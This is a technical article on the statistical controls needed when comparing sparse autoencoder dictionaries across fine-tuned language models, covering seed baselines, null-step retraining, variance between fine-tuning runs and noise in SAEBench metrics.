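A frozen dictionary's overlap with a native one should be compared with the overlap between native dictionaries. If the frozen dictionary shares 28% of its features with a native one, and two native dictionaries share only 30%, the transfer may have caused almost none of the mismatch. This baseline requires at least two native dictionaries. They should match the frozen one in design, size and training length, because larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased overlap, and ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones.

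A latent without a counterpart can still have a good label. One Pythia latent fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. The latent's closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. On average, though, latents found under more seeds had better label scores.

Starting two dictionaries from the same random seed can inflate their match score. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, so a close match between two of them may partly reflect this.

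Cosine similarities between dictionaries also need a random baseline. Among m random directions with n entries each, the best match has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derived a more exact version of this formula that came within 0.03% of measured values. In a small model trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also found dictionaries whose reconstruction seemed to have converged while their agreement was within 1.5% of the random level.

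The amount of training data also affects some metrics more than others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, even dictionaries trained on 5 million activations came close to the reference on reconstruction and single-latent probing. Label scores sometimes improved with less data. But for one dictionary design, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million activations, and 29% did at 50 million.

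The 29% may be a smaller shortfall than it appears, since two full-size dictionaries with different seeds might not share many more latents, but the low figure at 5 million is harder to dismiss. A low-compute native dictionary can therefore show what reconstruction error is achievable on a new model, but comparing its latents with the old ones would reveal little about the transfer.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if they have the same objective, their data represent the same distribution, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. More data reduces sampling error but can't make the solution unique. If several sets of latents fit equally well, two dictionaries can learn different features however long they are trained.

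### Retraining on an unchanged model

Adapted dictionaries need another control, because further training can change a latent's direction even when the language model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* provides the data and code for an anonymous 2026 paper on this problem. The researchers adapted the dictionary at each checkpoint of a model's fine-tuning, starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary. Their control, called a null step, was to retrain the original dictionary by the same recipe on the unchanged source model.

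The project reports a "raw share" of 95.1% for JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 18. The documentation gives no formula, but the recorded quantities suggest that the share is the average turn of the decoder directions in null steps divided by that in real steps. If so, retraining alone produced about 95% of the movement that a researcher might have attributed to fine-tuning. Adjusting for dead latents, which don't move, lowered the share to 91.3%.

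For adapted dictionaries, this result means a latent's rotation is poor evidence that the model has changed unless it exceeds the rotation in a null step. The result doesn't apply to frozen dictionaries, whose directions can't move. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning left the model almost unchanged, because two changes of equal size can point in different directions. The researchers repeated the dictionary training with many seeds, but all the real checkpoints in a chain came from a single fine-tuning run, so the share might differ in another run.

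A control run has to match the real comparison in everything except the change being tested. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* gives an example using crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once to find features that only one of them uses. When both sides received identical activations from one base model, none of the 12 crosscoders produced such features, which is the correct result. When the sides received different halves of the data, the method found 50 to 200 times as many as in the real comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. A control can therefore show no noise if its inputs are identical, or greatly overestimate the noise if the two sides receive different text.

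### Fine-tuning effects and repeated training runs

Two fine-tuning runs with the same recipe produce different models, so a change after one run may not be typical of the recipe. Chen, Le and colleagues measured this variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), using frozen dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B. They multiplied the values of latents at layer 14 by those at layer 22 on 500 text prompts, averaged the products, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models was 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their sets of pairs.

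They compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning).

| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from source model | Runs farther from the source than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
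| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning replaced about 290 to 320 of the 10,000 pairs, but two runs of the same recipe differed by 175 to 195 pairs. The effect is real, and it also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but someone who examined only one run could easily mistake features of that run for effects of the recipe. The GRPO models had improved at their task, so they had changed in some way that this measure didn't detect. The GRPO runs also varied in length and reward, which widened the range of distances.

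The number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be. If fine-tuning had no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs, the source model would behave like one more run. With k runs there are then k + 1 models, and each is equally likely to be the odd one out, so

p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

is the strongest guarantee available, even if the measured effect is huge. Four runs give 0.2, and a tester would need 19 to reach 0.05. Comparing two recipes is more efficient. All four supervised runs moved farther from the source than all four DPO runs, and the chance of such a complete separation, if the recipes were equivalent, is at most 2 · 4! · 4!/8! = 1/35.

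The dictionary reconstructed activations from the source, supervised and GRPO models equally well, so reconstruction error would not have revealed the change caused by supervised training. When Chen and colleagues compared that change with the variation between GRPO runs, a random dictionary could detect it too. Detecting the change is therefore better evidence that the activations changed than that particular labels failed.

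Rebuilding the pairs on a different type of GPU also changed the results, by about as much as repeating a training run did. An earlier version of the study had mixed GPU types and suggested that DPO's effect grew with training. The pattern disappeared when the team used one type throughout, and they withdrew the claim. A tester should score the source and new models on the same hardware.

### Noise and errors in the standard metrics

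Chanin measured how much scores change when the language model and the dictionary stay the same. He ran tests from SAEBench five times, with different seeds, on one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that he considers reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
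| Label score, newly written labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The smallest reliable difference in TPP is almost as large as the score itself. For probing on five datasets, the smallest reliable difference is 0.035, while the gap between Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained and random-encoder dictionaries was 0.083. A transferred dictionary could therefore lose a third of its advantage over the random encoder without a detectable drop in its probing score. Using 113 datasets instead of five reduces the noise by almost a factor of nine.

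Even a metric with low noise can be invalid, and the two ablation tests, SCR and TPP, can give worse scores to better dictionaries. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. For two of the four dictionaries, SCR fell even with only ten latents deleted. On artificial activations with known features, SCR with many latents deleted was negatively correlated with the dictionary's true quality.

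This weakens the evidence from pruning studies. When Gupte and colleagues pruned Gemma-2-2B, SCR fell far more than reseeding would explain. The fall shows that something changed, but not that the dictionary got worse.

The other metrics had trouble separating similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of probing on 113 datasets. On several metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. A small advantage for a native dictionary over a frozen one could also be due to chance, so testers should train more than one native dictionary before concluding that the frozen one is worse.

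### Setting a threshold from a no-change repeat

Suppose a tester re-scores 1,000 old labels with SAEBench's accuracy formula. The tester first runs the test five times on the source model, drawing new passages each time, and gets scores of 0.842, 0.836, 0.839, 0.834 and 0.844. The mean is 0.839 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.0041.

For a scores on the source model and b on the new one, the threshold is

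threshold = 2.78 · s · √(1/a + 1/b)

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and accounts for estimating s from only five runs. The formula assumes that scores on the new model are equally noisy.

| Runs averaged on the source model | Runs averaged on the new model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.007 |

If the new model scores 0.829, the fall of 0.010 is within the noise for a single run but clearly beyond it for an average of five runs. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until a difference appears makes false alarms more likely.

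Chanin's 0.016 came from the same calculation, but a tester shouldn't simply reuse it. Chanin generated new labels for his runs, while a re-scoring test keeps the existing labels and can keep the same latents, so it would probably be less noisy. A threshold for the average also can't be used for individual labels, because their scores vary far more between draws.

Many labels can break without the average score falling by more than the threshold. A worthless label still scores about 0.71 on plain accuracy, so a label that fails completely loses only about 0.125. The average would fall by 0.016 if 128 of the 1,000 labels became worthless. With five runs on each model, the threshold of 0.007 still corresponds to about 58 worthless labels. Each failure would lower the score more under balanced accuracy, but the tester would have to measure that metric's noise and set a new threshold.

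A fall larger than the threshold rules out random variation in the test but doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the tester also trains four copies of the source model on ordinary web text, for as many steps as the new model had, and their label scores fall by 0.006, 0.008, 0.009 and 0.011. The new model's fall of 0.010 is typical of further training of that length. The old labels may well have become less accurate, but the tester has no evidence that the fine-tuning data was responsible.
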